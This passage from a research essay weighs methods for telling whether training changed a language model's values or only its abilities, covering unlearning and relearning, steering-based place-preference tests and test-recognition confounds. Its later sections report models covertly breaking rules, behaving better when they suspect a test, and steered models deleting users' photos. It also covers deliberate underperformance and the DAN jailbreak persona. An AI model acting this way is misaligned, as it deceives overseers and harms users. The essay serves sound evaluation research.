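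An easier approach is to ask the model how motivated it is. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, using five models and about 1,300 tasks, such as explaining code and counting to a billion. The models rated their motivation for each task, and also rated the task for interest, challenge, value, mastery and fear.

A factor analysis, which looks for ratings that rise and fall together, found a "want" factor (interest, challenge and value) and an "able" factor (mastery and fear). The two are distinct but strongly correlated (0.66). When models explained low ratings, some of their typical words were about boredom ("tedious", "chore") and others were about being unable or not permitted to do the task ("capable", "illegal"). A model may therefore report low motivation because it expects to fail.

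The reports predict behaviour to some extent. Models tended to choose the tasks they had rated higher in separate sessions, and higher ratings went with better work (correlations between 0.33 and 0.41). The link with quality is weak evidence that motivation improves the work, because an impossible task would get both a low rating and a bad answer.

Nahum and colleagues therefore kept the tasks the same and added a sentence before each one. In one version, they told the models that the task was probably too difficult, that effort would make "no real difference" and that there was "no point in trying hard". All five models then wrote shorter answers, and a judge model rated their effort and overall quality lower. Telling the models that the task was meaningless had a similar effect. Encouragement raised the models' reported motivation but had mixed effects on their work, much as the stated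 stakes did in earlier experiments.

A prefix doesn't change the model's weights, so the model was still able to do the better work. The prefix may have lowered the model's estimate of its chances of success, or led it to treat less effort as acceptable, but we can't tell. Alignment training could also make a model look less able than it is, as this one sentence did, but with nothing in the prompt to reveal the cause. A developer who needs to know the upper limit of a model's ability should test each skill under several framings and use the best result.

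### Recovery by brief retraining

When no framing brings a behaviour back, an experimenter can run a recovery test, which changes the weights slightly. The experimenter trains the model on a few examples of the missing behaviour and counts how many are needed to restore it. If a model that never had the ability would need far more examples, the ability was unused rather than lost.

The comparison is essential because training also teaches. A model that answers correctly after seeing the answers may have learned them a moment ago.

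Most of the evidence comes from research on unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget something specific, such as how to build a biological weapon. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to have removed, then tested them on other facts that nobody could guess from those. The retraining data couldn't have supplied these other facts, so any that came back must still have been in the weights. For knowledge from pretraining, the models recovered 88% of their original accuracy.

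Later work found that models can regain unlearned knowledge even when the retraining data is about something else. *BLUR* (2025) describes models that had unlearned biosecurity knowledge from medical articles and regained some of it after training on harmless general-purpose text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes the proper control, a model retrained from scratch without the material. That model should not produce the material after harmless training, whereas unlearned models tend to recover it.

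Newer methods of unlearning are harder to reverse. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), models treated with three existing methods quickly recovered the forgotten answers when trained on them again. A model treated with the paper's own method recovered them more slowly, but still faster than a model retrained without the data learned them, so it had probably kept some of the knowledge too.

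Recovery can also be partial. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses unlearning to imitate pupils who don't yet know a subject. Relearning restored much of the models' accuracy but not all of it, and the remaining gap was wider when they had unlearned 30% to 50% of the material. The models may have kept the ability that returned without using it and lost the rest, although longer relearning might have closed the gap.

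Experimenters might validate a recovery test by teaching a model invented facts, making it forget them and checking whether the test detects what is left. The results may not carry over to flattery, which draws on skills from pretraining. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) compares how two models that process images forget real faces and landmarks, which they knew from pretraining, and invented ones added by fine-tuning. Accuracy on the invented ones collapsed within one pass through the unlearning data, while knowledge of the real ones faded much more slowly. Deeb and Roger likewise warn that tests on facts added by fine-tuning may make unlearning look more robust than it is.

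### Fast suppression and slow loss

Luo, Lee and colleagues followed both processes over time in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (November 2026). They trained small models on an artificial language with a four-level grammar. Each symbol could expand in six interchangeable ways, like synonyms. They then continued training on text that used only three of the six.

The models soon stopped producing the three deleted forms. But when those forms appeared earlier in a text, the models still interpreted them correctly and used them to predict what came next. The models' internal representations of the deleted forms broke down only after training for orders of magnitude longer.

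The two changes had different causes. Training consistently pushes a model away from the deleted forms, so the weights that control output move steadily in one direction. Nothing in the training data pushes the model either to keep or to erase its understanding of them, and that understanding wears away through random variation between batches of data. If η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and t is the number of updates:

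- a steady push moves a weight by about η × t
- random changes move it by about η × √t

At a learning rate η, the time needed to move a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η for a steady push and 1/η² for random drift. If the learning rate is cut to a third, suppression should take three times as long and the loss of understanding nine times as long. Luo and colleagues trained models at three learning rates, and the results matched both predictions.

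They also tested recovery. At many points during the restricted training, they copied the model, trained the copy on the full language again, and counted the steps until it used the deleted forms at close to the normal rate. For comparison, they trained the same network from random weights.

After the deleted forms were suppressed but before the representations broke down, the model relearned the upper three levels of the grammar much faster than the fresh network learned them. Once the representations had broken down, it kept that advantage only at the top level. However, relearning slowed even while the representations were intact, because continued training kept making the deleted forms less likely, which took more steps to undo. The model also took longer to relearn the simplest rules than the fresh network took to learn them, at every point, since a fresh network learns them almost at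 once and has no suppression to undo. Slow recovery is therefore weak evidence that an ability was lost, although fast recovery is good evidence that it survived. These relearning times come from a single run.

A version of the experiment with ordinary language had a similar result. A model that had learned English and French stopped writing French well before step 100 of English-only training. If French text returned to the training data during that early period, the model recovered French immediately. Later, its ability to relearn French dropped sharply. Luo and colleagues found the same pattern with English and Turkish, but in larger models that write code, they found it only in limited cases.

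If alignment training works the same way, a short run would mostly suppress a behaviour, and a very long one could destroy the skill behind it. Luo and colleagues could prevent the loss by pulling the weights back towards their starting values during training. Preference training often includes a similar restraint, but it usually acts on the model's outputs rather than its weights. All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so the timing could differ under reinforcement learning.

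### A recovery test for flattery

The developer in the running example could retrain the model on flattering reviews of essays until its rate returns to 40%. If this takes 50 examples, while a copy with deliberately damaged skills needs 5,000, the trained model must have kept most of its skill.

Following Deeb and Roger, the developer should test the model on conversations, such as ones about business plans, that differ from the retraining examples. This safeguard is weaker for a skill than for facts, because a model can't work out one arbitrary fact from another, but a model that has learned to flatter authors may well work out how to flatter entrepreneurs. The damaged copy therefore matters more here.

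If training on flattering replies brought the flattery back, the developer still wouldn't know why the model had stopped flattering. The training could have reversed a change in values, removed a rule against praise or revived a habit. To study the skill of reading users separately, the developer could retrain the model only to name what a user hopes to hear. If that skill had dropped and returns after a few examples, but the model still gives candid reviews, the drop in skill can't be what keeps the flattery rate down.

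### Kimi K3.1 Pro and data that a model never saw

Developers can also try to keep a model from acquiring a skill. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, because anyone can download and modify the model. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot had noticed its models getting better at exploiting software flaws as it scaled up post-training. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning, and removed both while keeping ordinary coding tasks.

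Moonshot tested the resulting model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the released model scored 81.0%, while a similar version trained without the removal scored 90.5%. That version is an unusually good control because the two differ mainly in the data under study. The older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

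Removing the data doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks, but prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over K3 in percentage points, or about a quarter in log-odds. The rest of the improvement must have come from other training, probably including the coding tasks. The removal also came after K3's pretraining. Moonshot's announcement on its Kimi website describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3, so the model still had anything K3 had learned about security in pretraining.

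The 9.5-point difference probably reflects a real gap in capability, because the released model never received the training that produced it. Unlearning, by contrast, starts with a model that has already had such training, and often leaves much of what the model learned in place. Even so, K3.1 Pro might reach 90.5% after very little extra training, because it already has strong programming skills and considerable knowledge of exploits. Someone who saw only the fast improvement could mistake it for the return of a suppressed skill.

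Moonshot could check for that mistake by making the 90.5% version unlearn exploit writing until it scores 81% like the other version, then giving both models the same brief training in security. If the unlearned model improves much faster, the difference would come from knowledge it had kept, because both models are good programmers and start from the same score.

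## Choice tests made after the treatment is switched off

In most of the tests so far, the subject performs while the treatment is acting on it. Pharmacologists can instead give the animal the drug and let it choose after the drug has worn off.

### Conditioned place preference

In conditioned place preference, an animal receives a drug in one place and not in another, then chooses between the two places undrugged. The places are usually compartments of one box that differ in colour, flooring or smell. *Effects of imidazoline agents in a rat conditioned place preference model* gives a typical timetable for rats:

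1. On day 1, the rat explores a black and a white compartment for 15 minutes, and the experimenters record where it spends more time.
2. On days 2, 4, 6 and 8, the rat gets the drug and spends 40 minutes in the compartment it liked less. On the days in between, it gets salt water and spends 40 minutes in the other one.
3. On day 10, the rat gets no drug and can go where it likes.

If the rat now spends more time on the drug side than it did on day 1, the experimenters conclude that the drug was rewarding. The method also works for unpleasant events. *The IntelliCage System* describes conditioned place aversion, in which animals avoid the place where something bad happened, often a shock to the feet.

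This test still works when the drug leaves the rat barely able to move. The rat has nothing to do during the drug sessions, and it moves normally when it chooses on day 10, so impaired movement at that point can't explain the result.

Impaired memory can still explain a missing preference in a choice test made after the treatment is switched off. Suppose that hungry rats eat in one compartment while on the drug pimozide and later show no preference for it. Either the food wasn't rewarding, or the drug kept the rats from learning where they had eaten. Experimenters can learn more by varying when they give the treatment. *Salmon Calcitonin Attenuates Some Behavioural Responses to Nicotine in Male Mice* studies how a hormone affects mice's preference for a place they associate with nicotine. One experiment tests its effect on acquiring the preference, and another tests its effect on expressing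 a preference the mice have already acquired.

The calcitonin paper also discusses novelty and relief from anxiety as possible confounds. A drugged animal might take in less of its surroundings, then prefer the drug side on the test day because it still seems new. Relief is a particular problem in a biased design, where experimenters pair the drug with the less preferred side. If a rat avoids the white compartment out of fear, a calming drug could remove the fear without giving any pleasure.

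Experimenters can instead assign the drug side at random, but then some animals get the drug in a place they already prefer, which leaves little room for the preference to grow. *Drug-Induced Conditioned Place Preference and Its Practical Use in Substance Use Disorder* gives this as the reason for using the biased design. The choice of design can decide the result. In earlier work that the calcitonin paper cites, rats strongly preferred the nicotine side under a biased procedure but showed no preference for it under an unbiased one.

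Self-administration is a more direct test of whether an animal wants a drug. The animal presses a lever, and a pump delivers a dose through a tube in its vein. Rats and monkeys will press for most drugs that people abuse. But the animal is on the drug while it presses for more, so a sedative could reduce how much the animal takes by making it too drowsy to press.

### Two zones with the same description

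Switching off steering is much cleaner than waiting for a drug to wear off. Berg and Kaiser (2026) used this to build a place preference test for language models in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, where valence means how good or bad a state is.

The researchers made the steering vector from short first-person passages about four pleasant states, such as contentment and relief, and four unpleasant ones, such as dread and weariness. They averaged a model's internal activity over each group and subtracted the unpleasant average from the pleasant one. They also removed patterns prominent in neutral passages. A dose of 1 adds the vector at the greatest strength that passed their checks for coherent text, and a dose of −1 subtracts it at the same strength.

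In each session, the model "visits" two zones with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each. On every visit it writes a few sentences about its present experience. Berg and Kaiser picked one zone at random to have steering on, and left it off for the other. Steering is also off at the end, when the model has to name the zone it would like to continue in.

The models tended to choose the zone with the more positive steering, but this could be because the steering also changed what they wrote. With negative steering, OLMo-2-32B described one zone as "downright terrifying", and that description was still in the conversation when the model chose. Even with no trace of the steering left in it, a model could use its earlier descriptions to choose the zone that sounded nicer.

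Berg and Kaiser therefore made a version in which the conversation is identical at every dose. They first had the model write all 12 passages without steering. They then ran the finished text through the model again, with steering on only during the turns about one zone, and asked for the choice with steering off. As a model reads a conversation, it stores intermediate results for each piece of text in its key-value cache and uses them when it writes later text. Only these stored results differ between doses.

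They measured the model's leaning towards the steered zone by a choice margin:

margin = ln p(steered zone) − ln p(unsteered zone)

The effect of the hidden activity is the margin with the steered store minus the margin with an unsteered one. In one session that Berg and Kaiser print in full, the margin was 1.78 without steering and 3.53 at a dose of 1, which raised the odds in favour of the steered zone from about 6:1 to about 34:1. The model would have named that zone without steering, so an effect on the margin doesn't always change the choice.

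Over 160 sessions with OLMo-2-32B, the margin rose steadily with the dose. Berg and Kaiser repeated the test with 24 random vectors of the same size, which had much smaller effects. The result was clear in five of the seven open-weight models they tested, but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B.

Several checks address the kinds of confound that trouble the animal version:

- **Naming the zone.** Steering might just make a zone's name more likely to come up. When Berg and Kaiser asked which zone the model would rather avoid, the effect reversed in all five models. A model that simply named the steered zone more readily would have named it in answer to both questions.
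- **Memory.** They asked the models to repeat the first passage about a zone word for word. Accuracy hardly changed with the dose in most models. It fell at high doses in Gemma-3-27B and in Mistral-Small-24B, so damaged memory could play a part in Mistral's result.
- **Any meaningful change.** They made similar vectors for indoor against outdoor, large against small, and fast against slow. In the five models, these affected the choice less than the valence vector did.

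The valence vector had a larger effect than any of the 24 random vectors in every model except Gemma-3-27B, even when each visit had no description and consisted of just the zone's name and an empty reply.

#### Whose experience was it?

Another experiment makes it less likely that the models remember feeling good in one zone and want to go back. Berg and Kaiser rewrote the visits so that a person called Maya made them, and steered the model while it read about her visits. Across three models, this shifted the model's own choice 0.99 to 1.08 times as much as steering during its own visits had. When both visitors appeared in one conversation, the model's own visits had somewhat more effect. But steering also changed the model's prediction of what a third person, Sam, would choose, although Sam had never been to either zone.

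Berg and Kaiser conclude that the steering mainly makes the zone itself seem good or bad to the model, which then expects anyone to take that into account. The effect resembles a reputation more than a memory of pleasure.

### Choices made while the steering is on

Berg and Kaiser also ran a test closer to self-administration, with OLMo-2-32B only. They steered the model for two turns, describing the steering to it as an undocumented "adjustment", then gave it one tool to apply the adjustment and another to clear it. The model could use either tool over the next eight rounds. From the second round on, the steering was on unless the model changed it.

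The model cleared negative steering on about 35% of turns at full strength and 21% at half strength, compared with 4% to 5% of turns for positive steering and about 7% for random steering. It rarely used the tool to reapply positive steering. After the full positive dose, it did so at the first opportunity in 13.5% of conversations, at a strength it selected. After no steering, it used the tool in 10% of conversations, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

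The removal rates resemble an animal's escape from something unpleasant, but this test lacks the advantages of the zones because the steering is still active when the model chooses, and the text it wrote under steering is still in its context. Negative steering might make the model write as though something were wrong, and clearing an adjustment is a sensible response to such text.

*The Pain Axis* shows how much choices made under steering can mislead. In its main experiment, the researchers steer a model with a vector for a pain-like state while it picks one of two buttons, and in some versions the button that brings relief harms someone else. They tested three Qwen 2.5 models, which they had first trained to stop answering every question about their own states with a denial. Without steering, the two larger models almost never pressed a button that did harm. With it, the 32-billion-parameter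 model chose relief 55% of the time when this meant deleting the user's family photos, compared with 15% under random vectors.

That looks like a high price for relief until one removes the relief. When the button only deleted the photos and promised nothing, the same model pressed it 75% of the time. When relief was free and the other button did nothing, steering made the model less likely to choose relief, 56% of the time instead of 86%. These are some of its other choices, as percentages:

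| First option, with the alternative | No steering | Random | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos, or turn on a lamp | 0 | 8 | 10 | 83 |
| Delete the user's photos, or delete their spam | 0 | 19 | 61 | 94 |
| Delete its own weights, or turn on a lamp | 1 | 15 | 36 | 88 |
| Agree with a user's false claim, or correct it | 0 | 11 | 13 | 3 |

The steered model wasn't expressing a consistent preference for harm, though the table could be read as a value shift towards destruction. The researchers tested that reading by asking which button was better to press and which was worse. Without steering, the model always called the harmless button better and the harmful one worse. With steering, it named the harmful button in answer to both questions on 52% of prompts, and it never called the harmful button better and the harmless one worse. Berg and Kaiser's question about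 avoiding a zone can detect this kind of error.

A general loss of ability doesn't explain the choices well either, at least in this model. It answered 138 of 200 factual questions correctly with steering and 137 without, and it still got 99.6% of simple two-option questions right. The 72-billion-parameter model fell from 100% to 76.5% on the two-option questions, so its button choices are much harder to interpret. The effect also depends on a narrow range of steering strengths. At half the strength, most choices stayed close to normal, and at one and a half times the strength, they depended on which button came first.

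The researchers also found no relief seeking when the buttons were unlabelled and the model could learn what a button did only by pressing it. This is weak evidence, since the only reply to a press was "Done" and the model may not have been able to detect any change. When they then gave OLMo-2-32B Berg and Kaiser's clearing tool, the model cleared the pain vector on 2% to 5% of turns and random vectors on 7% to 9%. Evidently, two vectors whose names both sound unpleasant can have quite different effects.

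### "Value neurons" that may be a matter of ability

Names are more confusing in a study where researchers switch off part of a model. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a small network to predict from a model's internal activity whether the model would get a problem right. The network predicted about as well from less than 1% of the positions in that activity as from all of them. The researchers call these few positions value neurons.

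They then set the top 1% to zero in a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had been through reinforcement learning. Accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Zeroing the same number of random positions left it at 74.6% on average. In one of the layers, they also compared different kinds of task:

| Test | Before | After |
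|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| School mathematics | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| Science questions | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| Factual recall (PopQA) | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| Factual recall (EntityQuestions) | 27.2% | 24.2% |

Removing value neurons ruins reasoning and spares knowledge, but these results don't show that the model gives less weight to getting answers right. "Value" here is a reinforcement learning term for the expected chance of ending up with a correct answer. In the earlier formula for choice, that expectation is part of the model's beliefs about outcomes, not the weight it gives them. A student who can no longer tell whether a proof is going well will do worse at mathematics even if she wants to succeed as much as before.

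The spared recall is also a weak control, because reasoning takes many steps and small errors add up. If the damage cut the chance of getting each step right by 3.5%, a 20-step solution would succeed about half as often, while accuracy on one-step recall would fall by about 1.5 points. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. They note that the positions they zeroed may overlap with ones where activity is unusually large, and that disturbing those might harm reasoning whatever they represent.

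Simple choices that need no reasoning would be more informative. An experimenter could check whether the damaged model still picks the same outcomes, and whether it stops attempting problems or works through them and makes mistakes. If its preferences are unchanged and it still attempts problems, the damage is a capability shift.

### Felt value, preference and judgement

The philosopher Iwan Williams raises a more general doubt about experiments of this kind in *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), which examines three other studies that claim to find something like pleasure, emotion or welfare in language models. Williams sets aside whether models are conscious and asks whether the states in question do what pleasant and unpleasant states do in people and animals. Williams concludes that the evidence doesn't distinguish pleasant or unpleasant states from a preference, a judgement that something is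 good, a belief about somebody's feelings, or role-play.

One of the three studies gave models a way to end conversations, and they tended to use it on conversations they rated as less happy. Williams points out that a model might simply have learned which topics are inappropriate, which would lead it both to end those conversations and to rate them as less happy.

Williams proposes testing whether a model acts to change its own state, as a person does by taking a painkiller. The model would choose among three unmarked buttons, one that adds to the supposed valence, one that subtracts from it and one that does nothing. It would write nothing between choices, so it couldn't judge its state by reading its own words. Berg and Kaiser's clearing tool is similar but lacks this safeguard against the model reading its own words. Their zone test has the safeguard, but the model chooses a place rather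 than acting to change its own state.

Williams also argues that pleasures and pains belong to whoever has them, and being in pain differs from believing that someone else is in pain. By that standard, the results with Maya and Sam are evidence against interpreting Berg and Kaiser's effect as felt value. If the model instead judged one zone to be a good place, that would explain why it expects Sam to prefer that zone too.

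The objection matters a great deal for the welfare of AI systems but less for telling value shifts from capability shifts, because a value shift doesn't have to involve feeling. If training made a model prefer accuracy without taking any pleasure in it, the developer would still have what they wanted.

Steering probably changes the model's judgement of how good a zone is, which is closer to a belief about the zone than to a preference weight. The weight determines how strongly that judgement affects the choice, and therefore how steeply the choice margin rises with the dose. A developer looking for a value shift should compare these slopes rather than single choices.

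### From steering to training

Training doesn't wear off, so a trained model makes every choice in its trained state. A partial exception is the adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers often train while leaving the original weights alone, and that they can detach. They could attach the adapter in one zone, leave it off in the other, and detach it for the choice. But this would only show whether the original model favours the zone where the adapter was attached, while the developer wants to know what the trained model favours.

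The experiment with calcitonin and nicotine is a better pattern. Calcitonin is the treatment under study, and nicotine provides the reward. For a model, training is the treatment and steering provides the reward. The developer runs the same zone test before and after training and compares the slopes.

Berg and Kaiser did this with four checkpoints of OLMo-2-32B, with 80 sessions each. Every checkpoint read the same passages with the same vector switched on or off. The final model had written these passages under steering. The effect of the hidden activity was nearly absent in the base model and still small after supervised fine-tuning. It reached roughly its final size during direct preference optimisation, and the last stage, reinforcement learning, reduced it slightly.

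Comparing several checkpoints, rather than running a single before-and-after test, shows at which stage a change appeared and lets researchers check what stayed the same. Berg and Kaiser built the valence vector separately at each checkpoint and found that all four pointed in almost the same direction, with a similarity above 0.995, where 1 means identical. The base model already distinguished pleasant from unpleasant passages in much the same way as the later checkpoints. The distinction's effect on the model's choices did change, as one would expect from a value shift.

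A capability shift could produce some of the same rise. A base model doesn't reliably answer questions, so it may not have been choosing at all. The visible text hardly affected its choice either, even when it described one zone as frightening and the other as delightful. The effect of the text grew over the same stages as the effect of the hidden activity. The fine-tuned checkpoint is a better baseline because it had learned to follow instructions, but it may still have been worse than the preference-trained checkpoint at making a choice on request. Asking each checkpoint which zone the passages described as frightening would help. If the fine-tuned and preference-trained checkpoints answered equally well, the difference in slope would be much stronger evidence of a change in values.

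It is also unclear which aspect of the preference stage caused the rise. The stages differ in both data and amount of training, and Berg and Kaiser followed only one family of checkpoints. Testing a sham-trained copy, trained the same way but on preferences about spelling, would show whether training on any kind of comparison has this effect.

Training can't be switched off, so the checkpoint is in its trained state both when it reads about the zones and when it chooses. The rise could therefore come from storing a stronger trace or from using the trace more. Checkpoints of one model have the same structure, so an experimenter could try having one read the passages under steering and another choose using the activity the first one stored. If activity stored by the fine-tuned checkpoint changed the choices of the preference-trained one, the trace was already there and training changed how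 the model uses it. The swap might fail, because even small weight differences could make the stored activity useless to the other checkpoint.

The developer in the running example could adapt the zone test to flattery. The steering vector would come from passages about pleased and displeased users, and the visits would be conversations that all use the same neutral wording. The model doesn't need skill at reading users or writing praise to choose a zone. The slope for pleased users could then be compared with the slope for something unrelated, such as pleasant scenery, that starts at a similar level. If only the slope for pleased users drops after training, lost skill is a poor explanation for the drop.

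## Test recognition and role-play as rival explanations

A trained model may also behave well for reasons that have little to do with what it values or can do. It may recognise a test, continue a familiar kind of text in the usual way, or play a character. The model in the running example could flatter 13% of test users but still flatter 40% of real ones.

Psychologists have a similar problem with people. In 1962 Martin Orne described how participants who work out what result the experimenter expects can produce that result. He called the cues that reveal the expected result "demand characteristics".

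### Three criteria from psychiatry

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) sets out an evidence standard for studies that describe AI systems in psychiatric terms. In one such study, Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 a 20-item anxiety questionnaire. Its answers indicated little or no anxiety at first, but high anxiety after a story about a traumatic event, such as a car accident. A relaxation text then brought the score partway back down.

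GPT-4 may have entered a state that works like anxiety. But its training text also describes how people answer such questions after a trauma, so it could produce the same scores by continuing the text as those descriptions suggest. Schulz and Scheuber call this explanation extrapolation. Their standard has three criteria:

- **Cause.** The experimenter compares the model with an identical copy that did not have the experience, and checks whether the change survives a new conversation. The experimenter also establishes whether an ability or a disposition changed. A disposition is what a model does when its abilities are intact, so it covers values but also habits and rules.
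- **Alternatives.** The experimenter rules out every explanation that involves no process shared with people.
- **Correspondence.** The results match one theory of the human process and contradict its rivals.

A dispute over why animals become passive after inescapable shocks shows why the correspondence criterion requires more than a resemblance. Seligman and Maier gave dogs electric shocks that they could not stop. Later, when the dogs could escape, they didn't try. They may have learned that their actions had no effect. Alternatively, passivity may be the default response to prolonged shock, which animals learn to suppress when they can end the shocks. Both theories predicted the same behaviour in decades of experiments.

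In 2005, Amat and colleagues silenced part of the prefrontal cortex in rats while the rats ended their shocks by turning a wheel. Although these rats had control over the shocks, and so had no reason to learn helplessness, a day later they were as passive as rats that had never had control. This supports the default theory.

### Scores far below chance

Schulz and Scheuber took the alternatives criterion from clinical neuropsychology. A patient may score low on a memory test because of poor memory, poor concentration, refusal to engage or deliberate underperformance. One check is a recognition test with two possible answers to each question. Someone who remembers nothing should get about half right by guessing, and it is hard to score far below half without knowing the answers.

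Suppose the developer shows the trained model 100 conversations and asks whether each user hopes for praise or for permission to abandon the essay. Guessing would produce 30 or fewer correct answers only about once in 25,000 tests. If the model gets 30 right, it can almost certainly still tell the two kinds of user apart, although the score would ordinarily suggest that it had lost the skill. A score of 45 is much less informative, because guessing produces 45 or fewer about 18% of the time.

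A score far below chance doesn't prove that a model is underperforming on purpose. It may have misread the question or learned false answers, like the models in *Knowingly Wrong*. A model that always picks the first option will also score badly if the right answer usually comes second, so the developer should balance the order of the options and try several wordings. A score at or above chance doesn't show that the model did its best, either.

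### Forecasts by independent models

To test the extrapolation explanation, Schulz and Scheuber ask whether other language models can predict the result. The experimenter gives at least two models from other developers the text used in the experiment and a description of what will be measured. Using several wordings of the question, the experimenter asks each model to predict the result for a person who has read the text and for a model that has read it. The experimenter decides beforehand how close a prediction must be to count as a match. A copy of the tested model would be a poor choice of predictor, because its prediction might match only because the same weights produced both answers.

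If the forecasts match the model's answers, the experiment can't distinguish a real state from a continuation of the text. The state may still exist, since a model that had it would give the same answers. If the forecasts are wrong and the result recurs in repeated runs, researchers have a reason to look inside the model for what produced it.

Schulz and Scheuber tried this on the anxiety study. Three forecasting models from other developers predicted that anxiety scores would rise after the trauma stories and fall after the relaxation texts, and by how much. When the researchers repeated the experiment on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell further after the relaxation texts than any of the forecasts. That result needs an explanation, but it isn't by itself evidence of anxiety.

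The same doubt applies to response curves that use stated stakes. If other models can predict from the prompt how often a model will give up points to avoid pain, its choices may only reflect what people usually write about pain. Berg and Kaiser's zone test is less open to this objection because the text was identical at every dose. Forecasting is also a rough method, since the forecasting models may miss a result because they are sensitive to wording, and Schulz and Scheuber have tried it on only one published study.

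### The told copy

Training changes a model's weights, so there may be no text in the prompt for a forecasting model to read. For this case, Schulz and Scheuber propose a "told copy", which is the model as it was before the training, with either the training examples or a description of the training in its prompt. The told copy takes the same test as the trained model.

Suppose the told copy flatters in about 13% of conversations. Then reading about the training is enough to produce the whole fall from 40%. The told copy's weights haven't changed, so a model can flatter this rarely without having lost the skill, although the trained model might have lost it. The told copy may have become candid because it inferred what the developers wanted, and the same may be true of the trained model.

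If the told copy still flatters in 40% of conversations, training did something that the description didn't. That could be a value shift or a capability shift, and the told copy can't show which. The developer also needs to check that the copy can use such a description, for example by describing training that favoured British spelling and seeing whether the copy adopts it.

The effects of reading about something and being trained on it may also differ in ways that a single test doesn't reveal. Olsson and Phelps taught people to fear a face by shocking them when it appeared, letting them watch someone else get the shock, or telling them to expect one. All three groups reacted similarly when they could see the face. When it appeared too briefly to see consciously, the people who had only been told about the shock no longer reacted. A told copy and a trained model might likewise behave alike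 on the flattery test but differ on a less direct one, such as the zone test.

### The persona test

Checking for test recognition doesn't rule out the possibility that training has strengthened a character the model learned from text. Schulz and Scheuber cite an experiment that rewarded a reasoning model for incorrect advice. The model's written reasoning then mentioned characters such as DAN, a persona people invented to get models to drop their safety rules, more often.

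Training on candid reviews might likewise strengthen the character of a blunt critic. Schulz and Scheuber suggest two tests. The first is to tell a copy of the model without this training to play the character and see whether it shows the same change as the trained model. The second is to remove an internal feature associated with the character from the trained model and see whether the change remains.

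The flattery rate is a poor measure for the first test because a copy playing a blunt critic would probably flatter less too. The developer needs a situation in which a blunt critic and a model that values accuracy would behave differently, such as when a user is convinced that an excellent essay is worthless. A blunt critic would look for faults, while a model that values accuracy should say that the essay is good.

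Playing a character and having a value may not always be different things. If a model plays a candid character in every situation, its choices give more weight to accuracy, and a developer can predict them on that basis. The distinction matters if the character appears only in certain settings, such as formal essay reviews. The developer can check for this by testing the model in formats and on topics that don't resemble the training data. A few consistent results still wouldn't show how the model behaves in untested settings.

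### The audit of 43 studies

Schulz and Scheuber applied their criteria to 43 published studies, of which 25 were about emotion or psychopathology in language models, 11 were about AI safety and 7 were about agents that learn by trial and error:

| Criterion | Met | Partly met | Not tested | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 11 | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Alternatives | 0 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| Correspondence | 0 | 8 | 35 | 0 |

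The alternatives criterion didn't apply to one study. Most studies had an identical copy for comparison, but many recorded only a questionnaire score or an output, which can't show whether an ability or a disposition has changed.

No study of a machine trained on text used a forecast or a told copy to exclude extrapolation, so that explanation remained untested in 27 studies. It did not apply to nine others, because the agents had never learned from text or every condition used the same input. The remaining seven studies induced no state. "Contradicted" means a study's own data supported an alternative explanation. In 12 of the 13 contradicted studies, a description, an instruction or a change in the content of the input was enough to reproduce at least part of the effect.

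These ratings describe the studies' designs and don't show that the effects were unreal. None of the safety studies tested correspondence, but that isn't a fault, because they weren't trying to model a psychiatric process. Two language models coded the studies, and no human checked the coding. The models agreed on the extrapolation classification for 41 of the 43 studies, but agreed less often on the alternatives criterion as a whole.

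### Training that also changes test recognition

In 2025, Schoen and colleagues trained two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, against covert behaviour, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding important information. In tests, o3's rate of covert behaviour fell from 13% to 0.4%. But both models also wrote more often that they might be in a test. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (September 2025), a review of recent papers, this rate rose from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini.

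The researchers edited the models' written reasoning to test whether recognising a test affected behaviour. Removing this recognition from the reasoning raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and adding it lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. In log-odds, these are shifts of 0.74 and 0.35.

The models behaved better when they thought they were being tested. Still, the fall from 13% to 0.4% is a shift of about 3.6 in log-odds, and the test recognition that the models stated probably explains only a small part of it. Unstated recognition could explain more, because deleting a sentence from a model's reasoning may not remove what led the model to write it.

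Comparing a trained model with an untrained copy doesn't rule out test recognition as an explanation. Even if both recognise tests equally often, the trained model may have learned to act on that recognition.

### When a model almost always suspects a test

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents more recent findings from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the research, reports that in 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation.

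A model may consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it or behaving differently because of it. A developer could check for a difference in behavior by comparing runs in which the model considers this possibility with runs in which it doesn't. But if the model considers it in 96% of runs, a set of 200 would include only about eight in which it doesn't, which makes the comparison almost useless.

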